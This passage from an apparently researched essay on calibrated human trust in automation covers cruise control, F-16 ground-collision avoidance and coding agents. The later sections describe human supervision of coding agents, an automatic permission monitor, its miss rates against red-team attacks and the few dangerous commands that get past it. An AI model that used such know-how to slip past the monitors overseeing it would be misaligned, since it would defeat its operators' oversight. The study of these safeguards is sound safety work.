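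Steinmetz and colleagues describe level 4 as an aspiration for most systems and think a lower level will often be enough. In their example, an analyst working on nuclear nonproliferation needs a higher level than a curious student does. How mature a user's trust needs to be also depends on the use. Someone who asks a chatbot for dinner ideas has little reason to study its weaknesses.

### Five candidate signs

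A researcher can't observe maturity directly, but can look for signs of it in what users know and do.

| Sign | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user can say where the system fails | Ask her to predict whether it will be right on new cases | She may repeat a warning she has read, or know more than she can put into words |
| Her reliance differs between easy and hard cases | Compare how often she accepts its answers on each | She may go by what is hard for her, not for the system |
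| Her checks fall where errors are likely and costly | Record her checks and compare them with the expected losses | She may be following a rule, or checking whatever is quickest |
| An expected error moves her trust little, and a surprising one moves it more | Ask how likely an error is, then compare her trust before and after it | A small change may be indifference, and a large one may reflect the harm done |
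| She reopens the question of trust when the system or task changes | Change one of them and see when her checks and trust respond | She may react to every announcement, or react too strongly |

### Knowing where the system fails

Asking a user to predict whether a system will fail in particular cases shows what she knows about its failures better than asking her to describe them. Many systems come with a list of limitations, and a user can repeat the list without being able to recognise a case it applies to. Other users can recognise risky cases but can't explain how they do it.

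Suppose Nadia sees 40 prescriptions, 20 with familiar drugs and 20 with drugs released this year. The checker gets 19 of the familiar ones and 10 of the new ones right, for a total of 29. If Nadia can predict only "right" or "wrong" for each prescription, she might say "right" for every familiar drug and "wrong" for every new one. She would be correct 29 times, as would a colleague who knew nothing about new drugs and said "right" every time.

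The difference appears if they each state the probability that an answer is right. Nadia says 95% for familiar drugs and 50% for new ones, while her colleague says 72.5% for everything. A researcher can score each prediction by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and Nadia averages about 0.15 and her colleague about 0.20. Both have the right overall level of trust, but Nadia scores better because she also knows which drugs the wrong answers tend to involve.

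People often trust better systems more. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a review of 96 experimental papers, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) report that users can generally tell reliable systems from unreliable ones. But in some of the studies, people trusted good systems only slightly more than poor ones, so they trusted the poor ones too much and the good ones too little.

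A fault in one part of a system can affect trust in the rest, as in the experiment with four drones. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study by Kai Holländer and co-authors in which people trusted a whole system less after one subsystem failed. A researcher should establish that the parts fail independently before treating this loss of trust as a sign of immature trust.

Reliance can differ between easy and hard cases for the wrong reason. Nadia rarely handles cancer drugs, so she is more inclined to accept the checker's answers on them than on heart drugs. If the checker is also less accurate on cancer drugs, she relies on it more where it is more likely to be wrong. A researcher who recorded only that her reliance varied would mistake this for a sign of mature trust. Researchers therefore have to classify cases by how hard they are for the system. It also helps to measure the user's own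 accuracy on the same cases, because accepting an unreliable answer may still be sensible when the user's own answer would be less reliable.

### Checking where errors matter

Where a person checks a system matters more as a sign of mature trust than how often they check. Researchers often treat checking itself as evidence that someone doesn't trust a system. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) lists verification among the behaviours used to measure trust, drawing on a review by Kohn and co-authors. Lewicki and his co-authors classify checking and monitoring as distrustful behaviour.

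Suppose Nadia has 1,000 prescriptions and time to check 100. The checker is wrong on 1% of the 900 for adults, at an average loss of 10 per error, and on 3% of the 100 for newborns, at an average loss of 100 per error. The expected loss is 900 × 0.01 × 10 = 90 for adults and 100 × 0.03 × 100 = 300 for newborns. If Nadia catches every error in the prescriptions she checks, spreading her checks evenly prevents a tenth of the total expected loss, or 39, while checking only the newborns' prescriptions prevents 300.

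A researcher could therefore compare how a user divides her checks with how the expected losses are distributed. Nadia's newborn prescriptions account for 77% of the expected loss, so someone who gives them 10% of her checks is probably not thinking about either the likelihood or the harm of errors. The researcher needs an independent estimate of both, which is hard to get for rare mistakes. She also can't learn much about a user's judgement from this comparison if the user's employer decides what must be checked.

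Checking a machine also has a different effect from checking a person. Lewicki and his co-authors describe a 1958 study by Strickland, in which managers trusted an employee they had monitored closely less than one they had left alone, although the two were equally trustworthy. As with binding contracts, the managers gave him little credit for behaving well under supervision. A prescription checker runs the same way whether or not Nadia looks, so she learns something about it from every check.

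She loses that benefit if she checks only where she already expects errors. If she checks every newborn prescription and none of the others, she will learn a lot about how the checker handles newborns but won't notice if it gets worse with adults. A mature user would probably also check a few ordinary cases at random, even though each of those checks prevents very little loss.

### Reacting to errors and changes

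An error should change a user's trust only as far as she learns something new from it. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 1% chance that a recent update damaged her drug-interaction checker's list of interactions. A working checker misses half of the interactions involving new drugs, and she thinks a damaged one would too. If it misses one of these, she has learned nothing about the update, so her estimate should stay at 1%.

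A working drug-interaction checker misses only 1% of interactions between common drugs, but the user thinks a damaged one would miss 30%. If her checker misses such an interaction, the chance that it is damaged rises from 1% to 0.01 × 0.30 / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 23%. She then has good reason to trust it much less until she has investigated.

A researcher could test for this sign by asking users how likely the system is to fail on each case, then checking whether their trust falls further after the failures they thought unlikely. The driving-simulator experiments at Ulm University offer weak support, since drivers who knew that glare could stop the car showed no significant loss of trust when it did.

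A small loss of trust may also mean that the user didn't notice the error, doesn't care about it, or has made up her mind. A large loss may be a response to the harm rather than the surprise. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a study of tools that detect fraudulent websites, in which more severe outcomes made people see the tools as less trustworthy, though another study found that the stakes had no effect on trust. They also cite evidence that false alarms lower trust more than missed dangers do. A fair test would compare expected and surprising errors of the same type that do equal harm.

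Users often respond slowly and unevenly to changes in a system. In one study in the review, people judged a system that fell from 100% to 80% reliability to be less reliable than one that had been at 80% all along. When reliability rose, their opinion of the system improved less than the system did. In another study, Pop and co-authors found that people who expected more of automation adjusted more appropriately when reliability increased, but not when it decreased.

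A large change in trust can show that a user has noticed something without showing that she has responded well. Stephanie Merritt and her co-authors, who measured how much users' trust changed when the automation's reliability changed, warned that very sensitive users might overreact. How often a user checks the automation's work may therefore be a better guide to mature trust than her trust ratings. After an update, a user with mature trust might check more prescriptions for a few days before changing her opinion, and return to her old habits if she finds nothing wrong.

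The researcher could also announce an update that changes only the screen colours. Someone who responds to this as strongly as to a new list of interactions is reacting to the announcement rather than to what changed. A change of task also needs attention, even if the software stays the same. If the hospital opens a children's ward, Nadia's years of experience with adult prescriptions give her little basis for judging how well the checker handles children's doses.

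### Three users who test the signs

Owen, Nadia's colleague, has rated his trust in the checker at 95 out of 100 every month for two years, although an update a year ago reduced its accuracy from 95% to 80%. On a questionnaire, he looks like the most settled user in the hospital. He can list several of the checker's weaknesses because he learned them in his first year. Asking him to predict how the checker will perform on new cases would reveal that his knowledge is out of date, and the hospital's records would show that he didn't check its results more often after the update.

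Owen's trust isn't faulty just because it is stable. If the checker had stayed the same, Nadia's trust might have been just as stable, and a researcher couldn't have told from their behavior which of them would respond to a change.

Lena, another pharmacist in the hospital, accepts the checker's answers for adults but checks every newborn prescription because the hospital has always required it. The checker is worst with newborns. She therefore shows two of the signs without knowing anything about the checker: she relies on it less in harder cases, and she checks where errors are likely and costly. But she would predict its errors no better than someone who treated every prescription alike. If an update made the checker good with newborns and bad with elderly patients, she would keep checking the newborn prescriptions.

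Lena's case would be different if the hospital had based its rule on the checker's record and revised the rule after each update. She would still understand little about the checker herself, but her work would be as safe as if she did. The hospital would have the knowledge and respond to changes, and a researcher who studied only individual users would miss this.

Samir has used the checker 300 times without a failure. If it failed on 1% of prescriptions, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. His record is still just compatible with a failure rate near 1%, which would mean about ten failures in the next 1,000 prescriptions. This doesn't mean there is a 5% chance that the rate is 1%, because that probability also depends on what he had reason to believe before he started.

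The calculation assumes that every prescription has the same chance of failure and that Samir would have noticed one. If he confirmed 30 of the 300 answers, only those 30 count as successes, and a failure rate of nearly 10% is still possible by the same standard. If 290 of the prescriptions were for adults and 10 for newborns, the failure rate on newborns could be as high as about 26%, since 0.74¹⁰ is also about 0.05. This is why the definition requires experience to be varied as well as extensive.

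Samir's trust may be exactly right, but several of the signs can't yet be used to judge it. He has never seen an error, so nobody knows how he would react to one, and he can say where the checker fails only if someone has told him. The more reliable a system is, the longer its users will go without seeing an error. The hospital could help by giving him practice with real errors from other hospitals. Wischnewski and colleagues report one study in which training helped people calibrate their trust. It seems reasonable to count this practice as experience, since otherwise hardly anyone could develop mature trust in a very reliable system.

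### The limits of current measures

Existing studies are poorly suited to finding these signs. All the experiments in Wischnewski and colleagues' review took place in a laboratory or online. Few recruited experts, even for tasks that require expertise, such as screening baggage. Most participants therefore had little chance to develop mature trust in the systems they used.

The studies most often measured calibration by comparing groups. If people who use a more reliable system trust it more than others trust a less reliable one, researchers count their trust as calibrated. But if people rate their trust in a system with 90% reliability at 60 out of 100 and in one with 60% reliability at 55, the order is right even though the difference is much too small. Wischnewski and colleagues advise against this measure because it can't identify overtrust or undertrust. It can still show whether users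 distinguish between good and bad performance at all.

Other studies calculate the correlation between trust and reliability. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this method, but it has a similar weakness because it ignores the overall level of trust. If three systems are 70%, 80% and 90% reliable, trust ratings of 20, 30 and 40 correlate perfectly with reliability, and so do ratings of 60, 70 and 80.

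Eighteen of the papers compared what people did with what they should have done. In an experiment by Theodore Jensen and co-authors, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles, and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The researchers rewarded both speed and accuracy, so they could work out how many images a participant should delegate. Delegating 18 might count as overtrust, for example, and delegating 10 as undertrust. However, a participant might delegate extra images just to save effort. The method also works best when users can accept or reject each answer. With a self-driving car, researchers can do little more than observe when the driver takes over.

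Goroza and colleagues plan to measure trust, reliance and capability continuously on comparable scales. In their game, a player sorts puzzle pieces from a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work, from 0% to 100%, to a robot called Otto. Otto sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of pieces in time, depending on the round. The game pauses every 20 pieces so that players can report how much they trust Otto and themselves. The researchers had not yet reported results.

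Even with comparable scales, the best level of reliance may not equal the system's capability. The game's speed lets the player sort 80% of the pieces alone. Suppose she can always sort 80 out of every 100, and Otto sorts half of whatever she gives him. If she gives him 20 pieces, they sort 80 + 10 = 90. If she gives him 50, to match his capability of 50%, they sort only 50 + 25 = 75. On these assumptions, she should give him 20 pieces whether he can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of them, so a player whose reliance never changed could still understand Otto perfectly.

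Questionnaires can also mislead when they combine trust and distrust into one score. At least 16 of the papers in the review used the trust questionnaire that Jiun-Yin Jian and co-authors published in 2000, which has seven items about trust and five about distrust. Its designers found correlations of about −0.95 between the two sets of answers, but Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker correlation of −0.70 and recommend reporting the scores separately. An earlier validation with automation also suggests doing this.

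Scoring trust and distrust separately fit the answers better than using a single score, but still not especially well. On a common measure of poor fit, separate scores got 0.103 and a single score got 0.157, both above the researchers' limit of 0.06. They also found that trust was more closely related to positive feelings, and distrust to negative ones. This supports the distinction but doesn't rule out an effect of wording, because the questionnaire about feelings also separates positive words from negative ones.

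Their participants also watched systems that were either good or bad throughout. In one video, a chatbot answered simple questions correctly, and in another it said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the good chatbot an average of 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, and the bad one 2.00 for trust and 4.81 for distrust. Nobody saw a chatbot that was good at one task and bad at another, so the study can't show whether the questionnaire would detect the combination of high trust and high distrust that Scharowski and colleagues consider best.

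High scores for both trust and distrust wouldn't show which tasks a person trusted the chatbot with. A researcher could find out by showing people a chatbot that writes good poems but invents references, then asking all 12 trust and distrust questions separately about each task. People who had learned the difference would report high trust for the poems and high distrust for the references, while people who just had mixed feelings about chatbots would give similar answers for both tasks.

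## Trust over months and years of use

Most experiments on trust in automation last an hour or two, so they can't show how much a driver trusts her car's automation in its second year. Longer studies of drivers and fighter pilots have found that trust tends to rise with use. Drivers' knowledge of a system's limits grows more slowly, and some of it fades.

### Learning to use adaptive cruise control

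Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep a distance from the car ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues studied 15 drivers who had never used the system. The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months.

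The drivers' trust, acceptance and skill all followed the power law of learning, in which each further round of practice brings a smaller gain. For example, suppose a driver's trust after her first drive is 40 points below the level where it will settle, and the gap is always 40 divided by the number of drives. The gap is 20 points after two drives, 10 after four and 5 after eight, so her second drive adds 20 points and her ninth adds about half a point. In the study, trust had levelled off after five drives, a total of 185 km or three and a half hours of driving, and didn't decline afterwards.

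The drivers made five drives on one route, so they could learn from experience only what happened on that route. They tended to forget limits of the system that the manual had described but that they never encountered. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of such limits from time to time.

Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, includes a simulator study in which 51 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times over six weeks. They all used the same cruise control, but each of three groups had read a different description of it. One description was accurate, one left out the system's problems, and one warned of problems that never occurred.

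Trust grew steadily in the group with the accurate description. In the group with false warnings, it started lower but also rose steadily. In the group with the idealised description, it fell over the three drives and didn't recover, because the drivers kept meeting problems that nobody had mentioned.

The participants also did a visual task while driving, and Beggiato used how fast they worked on it to measure their awareness of the road. Drivers given the accurate description did less of the task where the cruise control might fail. Drivers given the idealised description did this only after they had experienced the problem once. Drivers given false warnings were already less alert to the supposed problems on their second drive.

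Forgetting the false warnings made these drivers' understanding more accurate, whereas the drivers on the real road were forgetting actual limits. Both groups had been warned of a problem and then driven many kilometres without encountering it. A driver can't tell from that experience whether the warning was wrong or she has been lucky with the roads and weather.

### Six months with a new car

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Of the 39 owners recruited, 37 completed the study. They took the same true-or-false test six times over about six months. Eight questions covered what the system does and 15 covered its limits, such as whether it detects a motorcycle that isn't in the centre of the lane. The owners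 also rated their confidence in their answers.

| Average result | First test | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on what the system does | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Correct on its limits | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Twelve of the 15 questions about limits were true-or-false, so a person who guessed those and failed the other three would average 40%. The owners therefore began with only a modest knowledge of the limits. The rise in their confidence was far too large to put down to chance, but their improvement on these questions fell just short of statistical significance, so it is much less clear that they learned more. Their scores and confidence ratings aren't directly comparable, because the confidence scale starts at 25%.

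Carney and colleagues then sorted the owners into four groups by their final scores and confidence. They were most concerned about a group of 12 who ended with an average score of 67% and confidence of 90%. Over the six months, this group's confidence had risen by 18.5 points while its score had fallen by 3.6. Some of this change may come from the sorting, because a group chosen for low scores and high confidence on the last test will include people who happened to do badly or feel sure that day. They would seem to have got worse even if they had forgotten nothing. The average for all 37 owners doesn't have this problem and also shows confidence growing more than knowledge.

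After six months, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator. Carney and colleagues compared them with two groups from an earlier study, one with almost no training and the other with a short but extensive introduction to the system. The owners knew more than the untrained group and less than the trained one. The trained group also reacted faster than the owners when the cruise control failed to respond to a slow motorcycle, though there was no clear difference between them in two other situations.

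The study measured knowledge and confidence, not trust. But a driver who doesn't know that the system may miss a motorcycle has no reason to trust it less around motorcycles. Drivers seem to learn this limitation slowly over months of ordinary driving.

### F-16 pilots and the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and flies it clear. Pilots have far more at stake than participants in a laboratory. The system can save a pilot who has lost consciousness or misjudged a dive, but it can disrupt a low-level attack if it takes over when there is no danger.

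Researchers working with the US Air Force studied pilots' trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) between 2015 and 2018. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on interviews from the first year and concludes that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy skepticism, blamed faults on hardware and gained trust when the system saved lives. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises all three years.

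| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

The activation rate is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over. In the first year, the system's errors left pilots uncertain about it, and few pilots knew much about how it worked. Some units flew with it off, and others turned it off for formation flights.

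Lyons gives several reasons for the rise in trust. The system saved a student pilot, and a video of this spread through the community. Chevrons on the pilot's display made activations predictable. Pilots practised with a related system that let them start a recovery themselves, so more of them knew what the manoeuvre felt like. The researchers also passed their results to the engineers, who improved the system.

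By the third year almost every pilot trusted the system, although it had apparently never taken over for about two-thirds of them. Their trust must have rested largely on what had happened to other people, which can be a good basis for trust. Suppose each pilot has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of needing the system. A pilot who flies for 20 years has a 98% chance of never needing it, so she will probably learn nothing about it from her own emergencies. But a group of 2,000 pilots will have about two emergencies a year, and all 2,000 can learn from them.

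Stories are a biased sample, though, because pilots will share a video of a dramatic rescue more eagerly than an account of a needless activation that ruined a practice run. A rescue also shows only that the system can work, and is little evidence of how often it activates needlessly. The pilots do seem to have kept track of needless activations. In the second year they grew more concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation, even as their trust rose. In the third year they understood the problem and could predict it, and a fix was on its way.

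This is the best evidence from long use that trust can grow for good reasons, but it doesn't show that the pilots' trust was calibrated, because nobody compared their ratings with a measured rate of failures and needless activations. The samples also shrank each year, and some of the rise in trust could reflect which pilots took part.

Success may also have led pilots to rely on the system in new ways. By the third year, the chevrons were part of training and operations for strafing, in which a pilot dives to fire at targets on the ground. Ho and colleagues had already noted that a display cue signaling an activation might change how pilots fly. If pilots now use the chevrons to judge how long they can stay in a dive, they are trusting them as a guide to flying as well as a warning, and the record of saves is poor evidence about how safe that is.

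### Why reliable systems make people less watchful

Complacency is the tendency to monitor automation less closely than it warrants. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it appears when people have several tasks at once, affects experts as well as novices, and doesn't go away with practice alone. If so, long use won't protect users from complacency, and may even increase it by giving them fewer chances to learn.

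Suppose a pharmacist, Nadia, handles 200 prescriptions a day and checks every answer her prescription-checking program gives. If the program is wrong 1% of the time, she sees about two errors a day and soon notices which drugs they involve. Then the company improves the program so that it is wrong only once in 10,000 prescriptions, and she sees an error about every 50 working days. She sensibly decides to check only one answer in ten, so she now sees an error about every 500 working days, or roughly two years. If the error rate doubled, she could take years to notice. She would also have little recent practice in spotting errors.

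Checking a better program less often isn't complacent in itself. But Nadia could be checking too little without knowing it, because she would see almost no errors whether the program made almost none or she missed the ones it made.

Evidence suggests that asking drivers how much they trust a system may not reveal how they will react when it fails. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, compared users of the system with non-users. They report that driving with it had harmful effects on behaviour when it failed. Users' reactions depended on how they understood the system, but not on how much they trusted it. Two drivers who trust the system equally might therefore react quite differently to a failure if only one of them knew it could happen.

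### How experienced users supervise coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code and take other actions on a user's computer. Their developers can see how users' supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, normally asks permission before certain actions, but users can let it approve some or all of them automatically, and they can interrupt it while it works.

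Experienced users of AI agents approve everything automatically in more sessions than new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does after one prompt, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grew with experience.

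Anthropic attributes the combination to a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs their attention. If they step in where mistakes are likely and serious, their behavior is what we would expect from mature trust. A user who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more often.

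However, interruptions could rise even if users' judgement doesn't improve. A new user can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval, but someone who has switched off these requests can object only by interrupting.

Experienced users' turns may also be longer. Suppose a user steps in once in every 100 actions. If her turns average 5 actions, she will interrupt about 5% of her turns, and if they average 9, about 9%. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when she seemed to be an expert. Expertise at a task isn't the same as long use of the agent. But if long use lengthens turns to a similar degree, experienced users may step in no more often per action than beginners do. The Decoder also says that experienced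 users don't intervene much more often.

The users may also differ. People who dislike supervising an agent may give up after a few sessions, so those with hundreds of sessions may have interrupted more from the start. Some beginners may approve actions one at a time only because they haven't yet found the setting that turns off approval requests. Following the same people from their first session would help separate these explanations.

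### Whether approvals were doing much good

It may be reasonable for users to review fewer actions if their reviews catch few mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't show that they approve by habit, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, though people can reject a plan because they want something else, not because they have found a mistake.

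An experiment in the same article gives stronger evidence of habit. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people also became less attentive to warnings as the warnings were repeated.

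The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they weren't working on their own projects and a bad approval couldn't hurt them. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic was using the results to justify changing its product so that an automatic check reviews actions in place of the user. This check blocked 89% of the same commands.

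Even so, the result bears on whether experienced users are right to stop approving each action. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and the damage takes 50 hours to repair. A reviewer who catches every dangerous command saves an average of 18 seconds per approval request. One who catches 13.6% of them saves about 2.4 seconds. If each request takes 5 seconds to read, the second reviewer would do better to turn the requests off. She would then lose an average of 18 seconds per command to repairs, so she would need another safeguard, such as watching the agent's work or running it where it can't do much harm.

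A user may therefore give fewer approvals because she has learned that they are of little use, or because the requests annoy her, even if she trusts the agent no more than before. Anthropic found that in June 2026 about half of the active users of its command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without asking, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed altogether.

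Researchers could test for maturity by planting mistakes in the work of agents that run without approvals. Some mistakes would be trivial and others serious, and some would be in areas where the agent often fails. Experienced users with mature trust should interrupt more often than beginners over the serious mistakes, but not much more often when the work is sound. The test would have to compare users who watched the same actions, to remove the effect of longer turns.

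*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that no earlier study had looked at how developers decide on individual requests as they come up during work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* adds that little is known about whether developers who give an agent more freedom are also more careful about the actions they approve. Developers' accounts of their own supervision are a poor substitute for observing it. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an eye-tracking study that found a gap between how developers meant to review code and how they actually reviewed it.

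Knowing the task may matter as much as knowing the agent. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, users who seemed to be experts at the task ended 15% of the sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, with clear evidence of success, compared with 4% for those who seemed to be novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, and everyone else 5–7%. An AI model judged both expertise and success from transcripts, and it treated correcting the agent as a sign of expertise, so the two measures aren't fully independent. Still, an accountant who knows how the figures should add up can recognise a wrong total in her first week with an agent, while someone without that knowledge may miss such errors even after a year of use.

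### When an update changes the system

Experience with a system is evidence about the version a person used. Gagan Bansal and co-authors pointed out in 2019 that an update can make an AI system more accurate but make the person and the system perform worse together, because it may introduce errors where the person has learned to trust the system.

Suppose Nadia has to check 800 prescriptions for familiar drugs and 200 for new ones. Her automated checker is right on 98% of the prescriptions for familiar drugs and 50% of those for new drugs. She has learned this, so she relies on it for the familiar drugs and checks the prescriptions for new drugs herself, getting 90% of them right. An update then makes the checker right on every prescription for a new drug but only 96% of those for familiar drugs.

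| | Prescriptions right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Old checker alone | 884 |
| Nadia with the old checker | 964 |
| New checker alone | 968 |
| Nadia with the new checker, if she works as before | 948 |
| Nadia with the new checker, if she relies on it for everything | 968 |

The new checker is much better, yet Nadia gets 16 more prescriptions wrong until she changes how she works. Until then, a newcomer who trusted the checker on everything would do better than she does. Bansal and co-authors call an update compatible to the extent that the new version is still right in the cases the old one got right. They proposed training new versions with an extra penalty for errors the old version didn't make.

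Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code changed in this way. Anthropic strengthened the check after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it. On a new set of attacks, the revised version caught about half of those the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. The revision was a clear improvement overall, but a user who relied on the check to stop an attack in that 2% would now be wrong to do so, and she couldn't learn this from the overall miss rate.

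Some evidence suggests that users don't sharply change how much they rely on an agent when a new model arrives. In the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. According to a summary of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that existing models could do more on their own than users let them. The Decoder lists growing trust among the possible causes, along with more ambitious tasks and steady improvements to the product.

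The smooth rise in working time across releases suggests that people carry the trust they built with one model over to the next. If they had reconsidered their trust at each release, the working time might have jumped or dipped at those points. But the rise could still be smooth if they did reconsider and moved to new models on different days, and the longest sessions may not be typical. Carrying trust over saves people from starting again, and it works as long as the new model fails in the same places as the old one. For some users of GPT-4o, the replacement behaved so differently that they thought what they had learned was worthless.

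A change to the rest of the product can matter as much as a new model. In August 2026, Anthropic began making its automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans. A user on one of those plans who had learned which requests to refuse now depends on a classifier whose mistakes she has seldom seen. The change also makes usage data harder to interpret, because a user who approves nothing by hand may simply have kept the default.

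Published tests can help users judge a new version before they have used it themselves, but these tests also go out of date. Anthropic's article compares the company's automatic check with the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using versions available on 17 July. OpenAI had released a newer version of its check by the time the article appeared on 7 August, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results.
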